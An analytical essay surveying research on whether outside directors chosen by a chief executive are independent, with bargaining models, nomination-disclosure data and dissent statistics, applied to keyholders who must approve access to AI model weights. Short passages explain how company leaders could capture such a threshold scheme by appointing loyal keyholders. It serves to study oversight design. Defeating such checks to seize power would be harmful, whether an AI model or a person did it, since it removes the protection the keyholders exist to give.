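# Are outside directors chosen by the chief executive independent? The evidence, and what it implies for keyholders to AI model weights

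## What independent directors are for, how they are chosen and how their monitoring is measured

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to oversee the chief executive, who often helps choose the directors. Researchers in finance, accounting and law have therefore spent decades studying whether people can be relied on to refuse someone who chose them. The question has lately come up for a proposed AI safeguard in which outsiders, appointed by a company's own leaders, would hold keys to its models. Nobody has tested such keyholders, but there are decades of data on boards.

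### What a board does

Boards monitor and advise. Monitoring means checking the chief executive, which includes setting pay and dismissing a poor performer. Reformers care most about monitoring, but directors have not always put it first. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a survey of the research, describes a questionnaire from the early 1990s in which 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45% said they oversaw top management, and 26% mentioned succession or hiring and firing the chief executive. Only about 4% of those directors were American. The chance that a US chief executive loses the job rose over the last decades of the twentieth century, which is some evidence that boards have become tougher since the questionnaire.

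Even a determined board is also limited in what it can see. Adams and colleagues doubt that directors can often detect managers' wrongdoing directly. Directors depend on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press, and exert their own influence mostly by choosing the auditor and overseeing the accounts.

An inside director is an employee of the company, usually the chief executive or another senior manager. Senior managers report to the chief executive, so nobody expects them to put up much resistance when they monitor him or her. An outside director is a board member who is not an employee. Researchers use the term gray director for an outside director who has a business, family or past employment tie to the company, such as a finance chief who retired last year or the chief executive's sister. An independent director is an outside director who meets the formal tests of having no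 material financial or family tie to the company or its chief executive.

The case for independent directors is that they have no salary or contract to lose by saying no. They can still lose their board seats, which they hold because someone selected them.

### How a person gets a seat

At a US listed company, the recommending source is the person or firm that first proposes a new director. It might be a sitting director, the chief executive, a shareholder or a search firm. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has required companies to disclose which it was for each new independent director. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) explains that the rule also covers indirect proposals. If the chief executive asks a third party to evaluate a candidate and the third party then recommends that candidate, the company must name both.

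The name then goes to the board's nominating committee, which either selects the nominees or recommends them to the full board. The board puts the nominees to a shareholder vote at the annual meeting. Normally there are as many nominees as seats.

Shareholders almost always approve the slate. Average support for directors was about 96% in the 2026 season up to mid-May, according to figures from the advisory firm Georgeson in *Proxy Season Early Review* (Morrison, 2026). In the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, 28 directors failed to win a majority in 2026, according to *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

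Nominees who fall short of a majority don't usually leave the board, either. Across that review's wider US coverage, 63 nominees fell short. When the review came out, four had left their boards, and boards had rejected the resignations of 11. Many companies use plurality voting, under which the nominee with the most votes wins, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote. Others require a director who falls short of a majority to offer to resign, but the board decides whether to accept.

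The exception is a proxy fight, in which dissident shareholders run their own candidates. Otherwise, directors are in effect chosen when they are nominated, before shareholders receive a ballot.

### The formal tests of independence

Most US listed companies trade on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq, and both exchanges require a majority of the board to be independent as a condition of listing. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts, and the compensation committee, which sets the chief executive's pay, must consist entirely of independent directors. The NYSE applies the same rule to the nominating committee. Nasdaq lets companies nominate directors through either an independent committee or a vote by a majority of the independent directors.

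Both exchanges combine a general judgment with a set of bright lines. At the NYSE the board must determine that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. At Nasdaq the director must have no relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgment. The bright lines then rule some people out whatever the board thinks. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's side-by-side chart of the rules as of August 2026, shows that they are close to identical on four points. A director is not independent if:

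- the director was an employee of the company within the last three years, or a close relative was an executive officer;
- the director received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, not counting board fees and certain pension or deferred pay;
- the director is a partner in the company's audit firm, or worked on its audit within the last three years;
- the director is an executive at another company whose compensation committee includes, or included in the last three years, one of this company's executives.

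(Some of these extend to relatives in further ways.)

The exchanges differ more on business dealings. The NYSE disqualifies a current employee of a firm whose payments to or from the company exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, and it applies to partners, controlling shareholders and executive officers. A director who runs a consulting firm with $10 million in revenue and bills the company $600,000 a year would be under the NYSE's limit of $1 million but over Nasdaq's limit of $500,000. If the company were listed on the NYSE, its board would still have to decide whether the relationship was material, but it could decide that it wasn't.

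Members of some committees face additional requirements. Audit committee members may not take any consulting or advisory fees from the company. For compensation committee members, the board of an NYSE-listed company must consider where each member's income comes from and whether any affiliation puts the member under management's control.

The bright lines don't cover who proposed the director, friendship, or a shared school or former employer. These omissions matter more here than the exact dollar amounts. NYSE (2026) lists the kinds of relationship that can be material, from banking and consulting to charitable and family ties, and adds "among others", so a conscientious board could count a close friendship, but it doesn't have to. The board making that judgment includes the chief executive's other appointees, and often the chief executive too. A person whom the chief executive picked by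 name can fully meet the formal definition of an independent director if they have no financial or family ties to the company.

The requirements also don't apply fully to every company. If one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors, the company is a "controlled company". It must have an independent audit committee, but it doesn't need a majority-independent board or independent nominating and compensation committees. A newly public company has a year to reach an independent majority. Private companies aren't listed, so the exchanges' rules don't apply to them.

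### What changed after 2002, and what the chief executive can still do

Most of these requirements date from the aftermath of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's directors paid investors $168 million, including $13 million of their own money. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, dealt with audit committees. The stock exchanges introduced the wider requirements for independent majorities and independent control of nominations. The SEC approved them on November 4, 2003, according to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*.

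Under the new standards, a chief executive can no longer sit on an NYSE company's nominating committee, though controlled companies and a few others are exempt. The NYSE also says the committee's charter should give it sole authority to hire and fire the search firm. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, judge that the changes substantially reduced the chief executive's direct influence on nominations.

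Informal influence is harder to remove by rule. Coles and colleagues point out that chief executives at least approve the slate of nominees. They can also suggest candidates, and the SEC's disclosure rule has a category for nominees they recommend. Sometimes they do much more. In 2011 Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the newly appointed chief executive, Leo Apotheker, sit on a special committee to find new directors. As Ferri and colleagues recount, that committee chose four people with professional ties to Apotheker, and investors and their voting advisers heavily criticized the board for it.

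The reform is also circular, because it relies on independent directors to pick independent directors. If the members of the nominating committee owe their own seats to the chief executive, the committee is no more independent than they are. Whether this is a problem in practice is an empirical question, and answering it requires some way to measure monitoring.

### How researchers measure monitoring

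Researchers can rarely watch a board at work. Adams and colleagues explain that researchers mostly compare boards that differ in something visible, such as the share of outside directors, and look for differences in what the companies do. The choice of outcome matters a lot because each one measures something slightly different.

**Dismissal after poor performance.** Dismissing the chief executive is the board action closest to a direct refusal. Studies usually measure it by turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to be dismissed when company performance falls.

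| | Chance of dismissal after a good year | Chance of dismissal after a poor year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| Board B | 6% | 8% | 2 points |

If good and poor years are equally common, both boards dismiss chief executives at an average rate of 7% a year, so counting dismissals would show no difference between them. But Board A responds to results and Board B hardly does, so Board A has the higher sensitivity and looks like the better monitor.

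Real studies have thousands of company-years and a continuous measure of performance, usually stock returns or profits, so they estimate the same comparison with a regression. In its simplest form:

chance of dismissal = a + b × performance + c × board trait + d × (performance × board trait)

If a good year is scored as 1 and a poor year as 0, and Board B has the trait (1) while Board A does not (0), the table gives a = 12, b = −10, c = −4 and d = +8, in percentage points. A good year cuts the chance of dismissal by 10 points for Board A and by 10 − 8 = 2 points for Board B. The number of interest is d, which measures how much the trait weakens the response to performance. Studies that report lower turnover-performance sensitivity for some kind of board are usually reporting an estimate like d.

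Dismissals are hard to identify because companies often announce a firing as a retirement, so researchers have to guess which departures were forced. Coles and colleagues count a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. That rule misses a 62-year-old whom the board pushed out and wrongly includes a 55-year-old who left for a better job. Such errors make the estimates noisier, though it isn't obvious that they would favor one kind of board over another.

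**Pay and its link to performance.** Pay levels are easy to get from company filings. Studies typically add up the chief executive's salary, bonus, stock, options and everything else received in the year. High pay alone is ambiguous, because the board might be doing a favor or paying the going rate for a hard job. So researchers also look at pay-performance sensitivity, often measured as the expected dollar change in the chief executive's wealth when the stock price moves by 1%. A chief executive who owns $40 million of company stock and no options gains $400,000 from a 1% rise. A chief executive with more wealth at stake bears more risk and can reasonably ask for more pay. Higher pay without more exposure to the stock price is harder to explain that way and looks more like weak monitoring.

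Future studies may have less data on executive pay. A proposal that the SEC (2026) published on November 13, which is not yet final, would cut the number of executives whose pay most companies must report from about five to two. It would also raise the reporting threshold for perks from $10,000 to $150,000. The chief executive would still be one of the two, but companies would no longer have to report smaller perks, which are a plausible place for a friendly board to be generous.

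**Shareholder dissent.** Investors who vote against a director or withhold their votes may be signaling that the director is too close to management. Ferri and colleagues use dissent this way. An advantage is that dissent can be measured for each director instead of the whole board. But it measures what shareholders think of a director, who may have done nothing wrong, and investors also use these votes to assign blame by role. *Proxy Season 2026* (Mishra, 2026) reports that governance chairs, who typically lead the nominating committee, still get the lowest support. Average support is also around 96%, so most of the variation is within a few percentage points.

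**Restatements and fraud.** A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements and fraud cases should be more common when a board is lax about the accounts. But studies can count only the errors and fraud that someone caught, so a company whose fraud stays hidden is recorded as clean. A vigilant board may also cause a restatement by uncovering an old error.

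I'd expect no single one of these to settle much, and agreement between several is worth more than a large effect on any one.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Even with perfect measures, studies of boards would face the problem of endogeneity. Boards are not composed at random, so a correlation between who sits on them and what they do may have another cause. Suppose companies where the chief executive helped pick most of the directors dismiss fewer chief executives. The directors may be grateful, or these chief executives may be good at the job and have earned both a long tenure and a say in appointments through their success. In the second case, replacing the directors would change nothing, or might make things worse. Adams and colleagues illustrate the general point with two imaginary companies, one of which has a larger board and weaker results than the other. Each may already have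 the board size that suits its circumstances, in which case shrinking the larger board would hurt that company, even though a line through the two data points suggests it would help. The most informative studies therefore use an outside event, such as a change in the rules, that altered boards for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance.

### From directors to keyholders

The AI proposal concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so some people worry that a few insiders could use a very capable model to seize power. A keyholder is a person who must approve a specified use of the weights, using a cryptographic key or a share of one. In a threshold scheme, at least k of n keyholders must approve access. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, any three can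 grant access, and it takes three refusals to block it. If the company's leaders appoint the five, they need only three who won't refuse them, and a check for financial and family ties might not reveal who those three are.

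## Bargaining models: why a chief executive who helps choose the board may still be monitored

Boards have dismissed some chief executives who had a say in choosing the directors. Chief executives with full control over that choice would presumably pick people who would never dismiss them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, try to explain such dismissals. In their model, the chief executive bargains with the existing directors over who fills each vacancy, and only a chief executive who looks hard to replace has much bargaining power.

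### The bargain over board seats

Adams and colleagues, two of whom built the model, describe it as a sequence:

1. The company produces a first round of results, and the directors revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability.
2. The directors keep or replace the chief executive. If they keep the incumbent, the two sides bargain over future pay and over who joins the board.
3. The resulting board decides whether to investigate the chief executive's ability further, which costs the directors time and effort.
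4. If the board investigates, it decides again whether to keep or replace.
5. The company earns its final profits, which are higher on average under an abler chief executive.

The chief executive and the existing directors disagree about step 3. A chief executive who has survived step 2 can only lose from a further investigation, and values being in charge, which no contract can make up for losing. The chief executive therefore wants new directors who are unlikely to investigate, while the existing directors would rather leave the board as it is.

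The directors will give the chief executive more say over board seats before they agree to higher pay. They already monitor about as much as they think is worthwhile, so the benefit lost by monitoring slightly less barely exceeds the effort saved. A raise, by contrast, costs the company the full amount from the first dollar.

Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, describes directors' preferences in the same way and supplies formulas that make the logic easy to calculate. Let µ be the directors' estimate of the chief executive's ability, measured as profit relative to what a replacement would earn, and let τ be the precision of that estimate (one divided by its variance). A signal y, such as a year's results, has precision s. After seeing it, the directors' new estimate is a weighted average:

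new estimate = (τµ + sy) / (τ + s)

The board investigates with probability p, at a cost to the directors of c(p). It chooses p to maximize δ × expected profit − c(p), where δ is its independence. A director who dislikes confronting the chief executive has a low δ. The best choice satisfies

δ × (V − µ) = c′(p)

where V is expected profit if the board does investigate, and c′(p) is the cost of a little more investigation. The difference V − µ is the value of being able to dismiss a chief executive who turns out to be worse than a replacement.

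Here is an example with invented numbers. The directors start with µ = 0, so they expect the chief executive to do as well as a replacement. Ability and the luck in each year's results both have a standard deviation of $10 million a year. The two precisions are therefore equal, so the new estimate is halfway between zero and the first year's result. An investigation produces a second signal as noisy as the first. The current board has δ = 1, and c(p) = p² in millions of dollars. The chief executive wants to fill the one vacancy with a friendlier candidate, who would lower the board's δ to 0.9.

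| | After a result of +$2 million | After a result of +$10 million |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate of ability | +$1 million | +$5 million |
| Chance that an investigation would lead to dismissal | 40% | 11% |
| Value of investigating (V − µ) | $1.18 million | $0.22 million |
| Chance that the current board would investigate | 59% | 11% |
| Cost to the current directors of the friendlier candidate | about $3,500 | about $120 |

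After the strong year, losing the chief executive would cost the company about $5 million, compared with $1 million after the mediocre one, so the chief executive can ask for more. The directors also give up much less by accepting the friendlier candidate, because they hardly planned to investigate anyway. The exact outcome depends on how the two sides split the gains, but both changes favor a friendlier appointment after good results.

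A result of −$10 million would lower the estimate to −$5 million, and the board would replace the chief executive. Hermalin and Weisbach assume that enough people want the job that a newcomer has no bargaining power. The directors can then fill the vacancy with the candidate they prefer.

### What the model predicts

Several predictions follow:

- A board's independence falls over a successful chief executive's tenure, most of all after strong results.
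- Poor results lead to a new chief executive with little leverage, and so to more independent directors.
- Chief executives with good records earn more and are less likely to lose their jobs over one bad year.
- Independent boards tend to stay independent, because they choose their successors from a stronger position.
- Rules that require more independent directors change little if they leave the bargaining itself alone.

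The prediction about pay and dismissals raises the endogeneity problem again, because a friendly board, high pay and turnover that depends little on performance can all result from the chief executive's ability. Hermalin points out that in the 1998 model, less diligent boards pay more only because able chief executives obtain both higher pay and less scrutiny.

This is only a partial defense of friendly directors. The directors weigh their own effort and discomfort against profits, so owners, who bear neither, would usually want more investigation than the directors choose. But the model does show that a chief executive can influence appointments and still face real monitoring, as long as the chief executive has to earn that influence from people who can refuse.

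### When owners might want a friendlier board

The models so far treat a friendlier board as a concession to the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that owners might choose one even if the chief executive had no say. They reason that directors need company information both to advise and to monitor, and that much of it comes from the chief executive, who likes advice but dislikes interference.

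In one model, shareholders first choose the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. The chief executive then learns which projects are worth considering and decides whether to tell the directors, who sometimes know already. The board does its own research and tries to take control of the decision. If it fails, it can still give advice. A better-informed board tries harder to take control, because it can expect to choose a better project. By sharing information, the chief executive gets better advice but is more likely to be overruled.

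The chief executive shares information if

(v₀ − v₁) + I × v₁ × (v₁ − b) ≥ 0

Here v₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, v₁ is the uncertainty that remains after good advice, and b is how much the chief executive values control. The first term is the gain from advice. In the second term, I × v₁ is the extra chance that an informed board takes over. Such a takeover removes the remaining uncertainty, v₁, but the chief executive loses control, which is worth b. If b is larger than v₁, the second term is negative and becomes more negative as the board's independence, I, rises, so above some level of I the chief executive stops talking to the board.

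In one case that fits the model, v₀ is 0.083, v₁ is 0.016 and b is 8.5. The chief executive shares information with every board whose independence is 0.5 or lower, and with no others. Owners can appoint an informed board at 0.5 or a fully independent board that is often uninformed. Adams and Ferreira show that either can be better, depending on how much the directors could learn without the chief executive's help. If the directors rely heavily enough on the chief executive for information, owners always prefer a board with which the chief executive will share it.

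The argument is sound, but it applies only to a chief executive who cares a great deal about control. With these values of v₀ and v₁, full independence causes silence only if b is above about 4.2, which is roughly 50 times the average loss from choosing a project with no information. The ratio is lower if the chief executive's favorite projects differ more from the owners'. Some founders may well feel that strongly, but it isn't obvious that a typical hired manager does.

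It also matters who chooses the board. In the model the shareholders do, and they accept only as much friendliness as it takes to keep the chief executive talking. By the same formulas, a chief executive who cares that much about control would want a board with no independence. So the argument supports having owners appoint somewhat friendly directors, but it is a poor reason to let the chief executive appoint them.

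This argument also applies more to some kinds of overseer than to others. Adams and Ferreira compare the single board used in the United States with the two-board system of several European countries, where one body manages and another supervises. If different people advise and monitor, the chief executive can get advice without inviting interference. Of the two systems, more independence can hurt shareholders only under the single board.

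Another argument for weak boards doesn't depend on information. Adams and colleagues summarize work by Almazan and Suarez in which a chief executive can work hard early on to raise a project's chance of success. A strong board could later push down the chief executive's pay by threatening to hire someone else, and a chief executive who foresees this won't make the effort. A weak board can't make that threat, which removes this reason to hold back.

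### Why a powerful chief executive might ask for more monitors

Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, find a case in which the chief executive does not want as few monitors as possible, contrary to what all this suggests. In their model, the board divides a fixed number of seats between monitors, who try to uncover what the chief executive knows, and advisers, who try to discover something new. The board can decide how much the company invests or delegate the decision to the chief executive, who always wants to invest more than is good for shareholders.

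Delegation is more attractive to a board full of monitors. Such a board has few ideas of its own that would go to waste, and it has a good chance of catching the chief executive in an inflated proposal. A board full of advisers is more inclined to take the decision itself. The chief executive's preferred board therefore depends on how far his or her interests differ from the shareholders':

- If the difference is small, the board will delegate anyway, and the chief executive wants fewer monitors than shareholders do.
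- If the difference is just large enough that a board chosen by shareholders would take the decision itself, the chief executive wants more monitors than shareholders do, because a monitor-heavy board will delegate.
- If the difference is very large, the board will never delegate, and the chief executive and shareholders want the same mix.

Baldenius and colleagues conclude that a legal minimum for monitoring, which is how they interpret the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, can help shareholders only in the first case. In the others, it either has no effect or leaves shareholders worse off by crowding out advisers.

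This result is a good reason not to treat a board full of auditors and former regulators as proof that the chief executive wanted scrutiny. But it depends on the assumption, very important here, that the board acts in the shareholders' interest when it decides whether to delegate, even when the chief executive has picked every director. The model is about which skills a chief executive would choose, and doesn't test whether the directors would be loyal to shareholders.

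### Ninety years of boards

Early tests of the bargaining model mostly compared different companies, with mixed results. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and colleagues found boards were less independent where chief executives had longer tenures and owned more stock, as the model predicts. Baker and Gompers found no significant relationship with tenure. These comparisons can't distinguish a board that weakens over time from a company that always had a weak board and happens to keep its chief executives longer.

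To separate them, researchers need to follow the same companies through several chief executives. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, did this with 87,734 company-years of data on US companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. They counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and didn't share the chief executive's surname.

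Most of the predictions had the right sign. Within a company, the independent share of the board fell by 0.15 percentage points for each year of the chief executive's tenure. The decline was concentrated among chief executives whose companies did well in their first three years. Independence fell after a company outperformed its industry, but the researchers found no significant decline when the whole industry was doing well. This pattern is better explained by directors learning about the chief executive's ability than by a chief executive taking advantage of any good year. When an insider took over as chief executive, the independent share rose by 0.58 points. In 96 cases where an insider took over because the previous chief executive had died or fallen seriously ill, it rose by 1.62 points, although that estimate is less certain.

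Dismissals and pay also moved as predicted. Pay rose by about 2.4% for each year of tenure. Departures were little more than half as sensitive to stock returns among chief executives with more than nine years in the job as among other chief executives. Among chief executives with very good results over the previous three years, current performance hardly affected the chance of leaving.

But the effects on board composition are tiny. The average board had about ten members, so at 0.15 percentage points a year, a chief executive's decade in office would replace 0.15 of an independent director. A company's own history mattered far more. Of the companies in the least independent quarter, 58.5% were still in that quarter ten years later. Hermalin and Weisbach expected boards to perpetuate themselves, but they didn't estimate by how much, and slow-changing features of a company could produce the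 same pattern.

Companies that hired a chief executive from outside did the opposite of what the model predicts. Board independence fell by 2.8 points in the year of the appointment, then regained most of that over the next six years. Graham and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs insiders on the board for advice, which is closer to Adams and Ferreira's view of what boards are for.

The link between tenure and independence disappeared after 2002, when the exchanges began to require independent majorities. At the same time, long-serving chief executives became more likely to chair their own boards. Hermalin and Weisbach had argued that if reforms left the bargaining process alone, "the equilibrium will be little affected". The shift towards chairmanships is consistent with chief executives bargaining for the chair because they couldn't get friendlier directors. This evidence is only suggestive,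 since much else changed in those years.

The strongest evidence against the benign interpretation comes from 336 chief executives who died or left because of ill health between 1950 and 2011. Stock returns around the announcement were about 3 percentage points higher when the departing chief executive was powerful, meaning that he or she had a long tenure, chaired the board or had founded the company. If these chief executives had owed their power to ability, shareholders should have been sorry to lose them. The obvious explanation is that some had stayed too long and their boards hadn't removed them. Graham and colleagues point out that the result could also fit an efficient bargain, in which a company rewards early success with job security, at a later cost to shareholders. Under either explanation, boards kept chief executives whom shareholders would, by the end, have been better off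 replacing.

Graham and colleagues also could not observe independence as the model defines it, which is a willingness to investigate. They could observe only past employment and surnames, so the chief executive's golf partner and the company's banker both count as independent. If chief executives bargain for friendly outsiders instead of insiders, the measured decline in independence will be too small, especially after 2002. A count of directors who joined after the chief executive took office would come closer to what the model describes.

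### What has to be true for the bargain to work

The reassuring part of Hermalin and Weisbach's result depends on three conditions.

Bargaining models assume that the existing directors are independent enough to refuse the chief executive's choice of new directors. A founder who appointed the whole first board never had to bargain over its members. Because boards change slowly, there is little reason to expect such a board to become independent by itself.

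**The directors can observe performance.** A very noisy signal has a precision s close to zero in the formula for the new estimate, so the estimate barely changes. A bad chief executive then looks much like a good one, and an investigation that relies on equally noisy signals is hardly worth the effort. Profits and stock prices are imperfect signals, but they arrive regularly and the chief executive can't easily hide them. Abuse of power may produce no signal until it is too late.

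**There is a credible replacement.** The board would rather let the chief executive go once it expects a replacement to be better for the company. If directors believe that only one person can run the company, that person has leverage before producing any results and may keep it after bad ones.

The directors in Hermalin and Weisbach's model also have a narrower job than many overseers, which is to investigate whether the chief executive is good enough to keep. Keyholders at an AI company might have to refuse a particular request from a chief executive whose ability nobody doubts, and the model's directors never have to do that.

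## Nomination records: who proposed each director and how those directors behaved

In the bargaining models, a chief executive with enough leverage gets friendlier directors. Friendliness is hard to observe, but nomination records are a closer measure of it than past jobs and surnames. For some directors, researchers can find out whether the chief executive was involved in the appointment, and then see how shareholders voted on those directors in later years.

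### Chief executives on the nominating committee

Before the reforms of 2003, a chief executive could sit on the committee that nominated the board, and some companies had no such committee. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) counts the chief executive as involved in either case. Its data are from the US between 1994 and 1996, when companies were already starting to remove chief executives from the process.

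Companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors appointed fewer independent directors and more gray ones. When they did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted significantly less favorably than at other companies. According to an earlier version of the paper (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1998), these independent appointees were also more likely to sit on many other boards, a practice that activist investors dislike.

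Now that the exchanges require independent majorities, the finding on gray directors matters less than the share-price result, which compares people who all counted as independent. Investors apparently thought less of an independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. But they may have been reacting to the company as much as to the person. A board that lets the chief executive run nominations may be weak in other ways, and each new appointment could remind investors of that.

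The measure is also crude, because a chief executive on the committee may have had no view on a particular candidate, and one who was kept off it may have suggested every name. Researchers needed to know who had proposed each director.

### A disclosure rule that most companies ignore

The SEC's 2003 rule was supposed to show who proposed each director. The SEC first wanted companies to name the person who recommended each nominee. Commenters objected that this could have a "chilling effect on the search process", so the final rule requires only a category, such as "search firm" or "non-management director". Chief executives have their own category, so their recommendations should still be visible.

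Most companies don't disclose who recommended their new directors, although they are required to. Ferri and colleagues searched the filings that companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, covering 20,746 new independent directors who joined US-listed companies between 2010 and 2019. They found the source of the recommendation for 5,590 directors, or 26.9%. Of the 4,327 companies, 59.1% never disclosed a source for any director. For about 1,500 directors, the company wrote only that the nominating committee had recommended them. Ferri and colleagues count that as no disclosure, because the committee ultimately recommends every nominee, whoever first suggested the name.

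Compliance has also fallen. In a random sample of 500 directors from 2004, the first year of the rule, companies disclosed a source for 40%. The SEC has done little to enforce the rule. Ferri and colleagues found only about a dozen letters in which its staff asked for a missing source, and a company that receives one only has to name the source. On May 9, 2018, the SEC asked Natus Medical, a medical-device company, who had recommended a nominee named Weiss. Two days later the company disclosed that its chief executive had recommended Weiss.

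Companies that never disclose who proposed their directors are mostly small, with average assets of $6.3 billion against $17.6 billion for the rest, and a small legal department could easily miss an obscure rule. Oversight is a less plausible excuse for companies that disclose only some of their sources. The same company was 5.7 percentage points more likely to omit the source if the new director had previously worked with the chief executive or another executive, and it was also more likely to do so if the director had no experience as a senior executive. Both traits are more common among chief executives' candidates than among search firms' candidates, so the records probably miss a disproportionate number of the directors whom chief executives proposed.

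### Who proposes directors, and whom they propose

Search firms proposed 42.0% of the 5,590 directors with a known source, sitting independent directors 28.9%, chief executives 14.7% and other executives 5.2%. Most of the rest got their seats through agreements with activist shareholders, mergers or spin-offs. Some directors had more than one source. Search firms' share rose from 35% in 2010 to 45% in 2019, mostly replacing proposals by directors and chief executives.

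So management openly proposed about one in five new independent directors, years after the reforms removed chief executives from many nominating committees. The real share is probably higher, given which sources companies leave out of their disclosures. In a 2016 survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by Kim, Fahlenbrach and Low, 52% of directors named management recommendations as a source of new directors.

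Ferri and colleagues excluded directors proposed by multiple sources from their comparison, and grouped candidates proposed by the chief executive or other executives under management. That left 1,291 directors proposed by sitting directors, 2,226 by search firms and 789 by management. They count two people as having a work tie if they were executives or directors of the same company at the same time.

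| | Directors' candidates | Search firms' candidates | Management's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tie to anyone on the board | 42% | 26% | 30% |
| Work tie to the chief executive or another executive | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| Had sat on a public company's board before | 55% | 69% | 51% |
| Had been chief executive of a public company | 21% | 33% | 22% |
| Women | 30% | 38% | 24% |
| Chief executive also chaired the board | 40% | 42% | 53% |

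Ferri and colleagues consider two reasons why a board might accept management's candidates. The chief executive may know impressive people whom the directors could not recruit on their own, or may be powerful enough to get loyal people appointed. Ferri and colleagues favor the second explanation because management's candidates had no more executive experience than the directors' candidates and had smaller professional networks. Management's candidates were also more common where the chief executive chaired the board or had been in the job longer, as the bargaining models predict.

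Their evidence on personal ties is weaker than it first looks. They emphasize that, among candidates with a work tie to someone on the board, the tie was to the chief executive or another executive for 84% of management's candidates but only 49% of the directors' candidates. That difference is large, but people tend to propose people they know, and when a director suggests a former colleague, the tie is to a director. Among all candidates, including those with no work tie to the board, the shares were 25% and 21%. Three-quarters of management's candidates had no recorded work tie to the chief executive, though some may have been friends or neighbors, which the data would not show.

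The result from the 1990s doesn't reappear in share prices either. Ferri and colleagues looked at 1,799 appointments that companies announced before the annual filing, when investors could not yet have read who had proposed the new director. Over three days, prices rose by an average of 0.06% relative to the market for management's candidates and fell by 0.13% for the directors' candidates, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Prices rose significantly only for search firms' candidates, by 0.19%, and the advantage over directors' candidates was no longer significant once Ferri and colleagues accounted for differences between the companies. One new director seldom moves a share price much, so this isn't strong evidence that management's candidates are just as good, but it also doesn't support the idea that chief executives bring in outstanding directors.

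### How shareholders vote on them

Ferri and colleagues judge the new directors' behavior by shareholder dissent, which they measure as votes against a director plus abstentions, as a share of all votes cast. They exclude each director's first election because voting advisers generally support newcomers. They then check whether dissent ever exceeded 20%, which is a high threshold because support is usually close to unanimous.

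Of management's candidates, 20% crossed it at least once, compared with 14% of the directors' candidates and 8% of the search firms' candidates. The pattern was similar among companies with below-median assets, at 24%, 18% and 13%. This gives some reassurance that the pattern would also hold at the companies that never disclose a source, which are mostly small.

Part of the difference comes from the companies these directors joined. Search firms tend to work for large, profitable companies, where high dissent is less common whoever proposed the director. Ferri and colleagues therefore run a regression that accounts for company size, profitability, valuation, stock returns, industry and year. In that regression, management's candidates are 4.4 percentage points more likely than the directors' candidates to face high dissent. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 8 points, so the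 difference is probably real but could be small. Search firms' candidates are 2.7 points less likely than the directors' candidates to face high dissent, about half the raw difference.

Management's candidates more often join boards that the chief executive chairs. The voting regression doesn't account for this, although Ferri and colleagues do when they compare the candidates' backgrounds. Shareholders who dislike a dominant chief executive may vote against the whole board. The best way to rule this out would be to compare management's candidates with other directors on the same ballot.

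High dissent doesn't seem to have made management's candidates more likely to leave the board. Three years after appointment, 73% of them were still on the board, compared with 69% of the directors' candidates and 68% of the search firms'. After the same adjustments, only the difference between management's candidates and the search firms' remains significant.

### Loyal types or grateful directors

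Chief executives may pick people who side with management wherever they serve, or directors without that habit may go easier on a chief executive who got them the seat. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. For both directors and keyholders, checking candidates' past records could screen out people who always side with management, but not people who become lenient because of who appointed them.

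Ferri and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at how shareholders voted on the same people at other companies before the appointment. The table shows the share of directors who faced dissent above 20% at least once.

| | On earlier boards | On the new board |
|---|---|---|
| Management's candidates | 17% | 20% |
| Directors' candidates | 15% | 14% |
| Search firms' candidates | 16% | 8% |

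The groups behaved much the same before their appointments but differently afterwards. If chief executives had been choosing people who habitually side with management, those people should have stood out on their earlier boards. Ferri and colleagues conclude that who recommends a director affects how that director behaves, perhaps without the director noticing, though they say they can't establish causality.

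The idea is clever, but the samples are too small to support so strong a conclusion. The first column includes only people with earlier board experience, and about half of management's candidates had none. That leaves at most about 400 of management's candidates and 700 of the directors'. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between them is more than 4 points either way. So the two groups could already have differed by 4.4 points, the adjusted difference on the new board, without the study detecting it.

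Dissent against management's candidates rose by 3 points, but the largest change in the table was unexpected, with dissent against search firms' candidates falling by half. Gratitude to the chief executive can't explain that fall. Some of these candidates may have tried harder to look independent, as Ferri and colleagues suggest, but many had joined the kind of large, successful company where shareholders rarely dissent. It is also unclear who had proposed them for their earlier boards. If chief executives had proposed many of them there too, the first column isn't a neutral baseline.

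Even a perfect version of this test would miss directors who are sympathetic to the chief executive who chose them but not to managers in general. An old friend of the chief executive might be strict on every other board and so have an unremarkable voting record.

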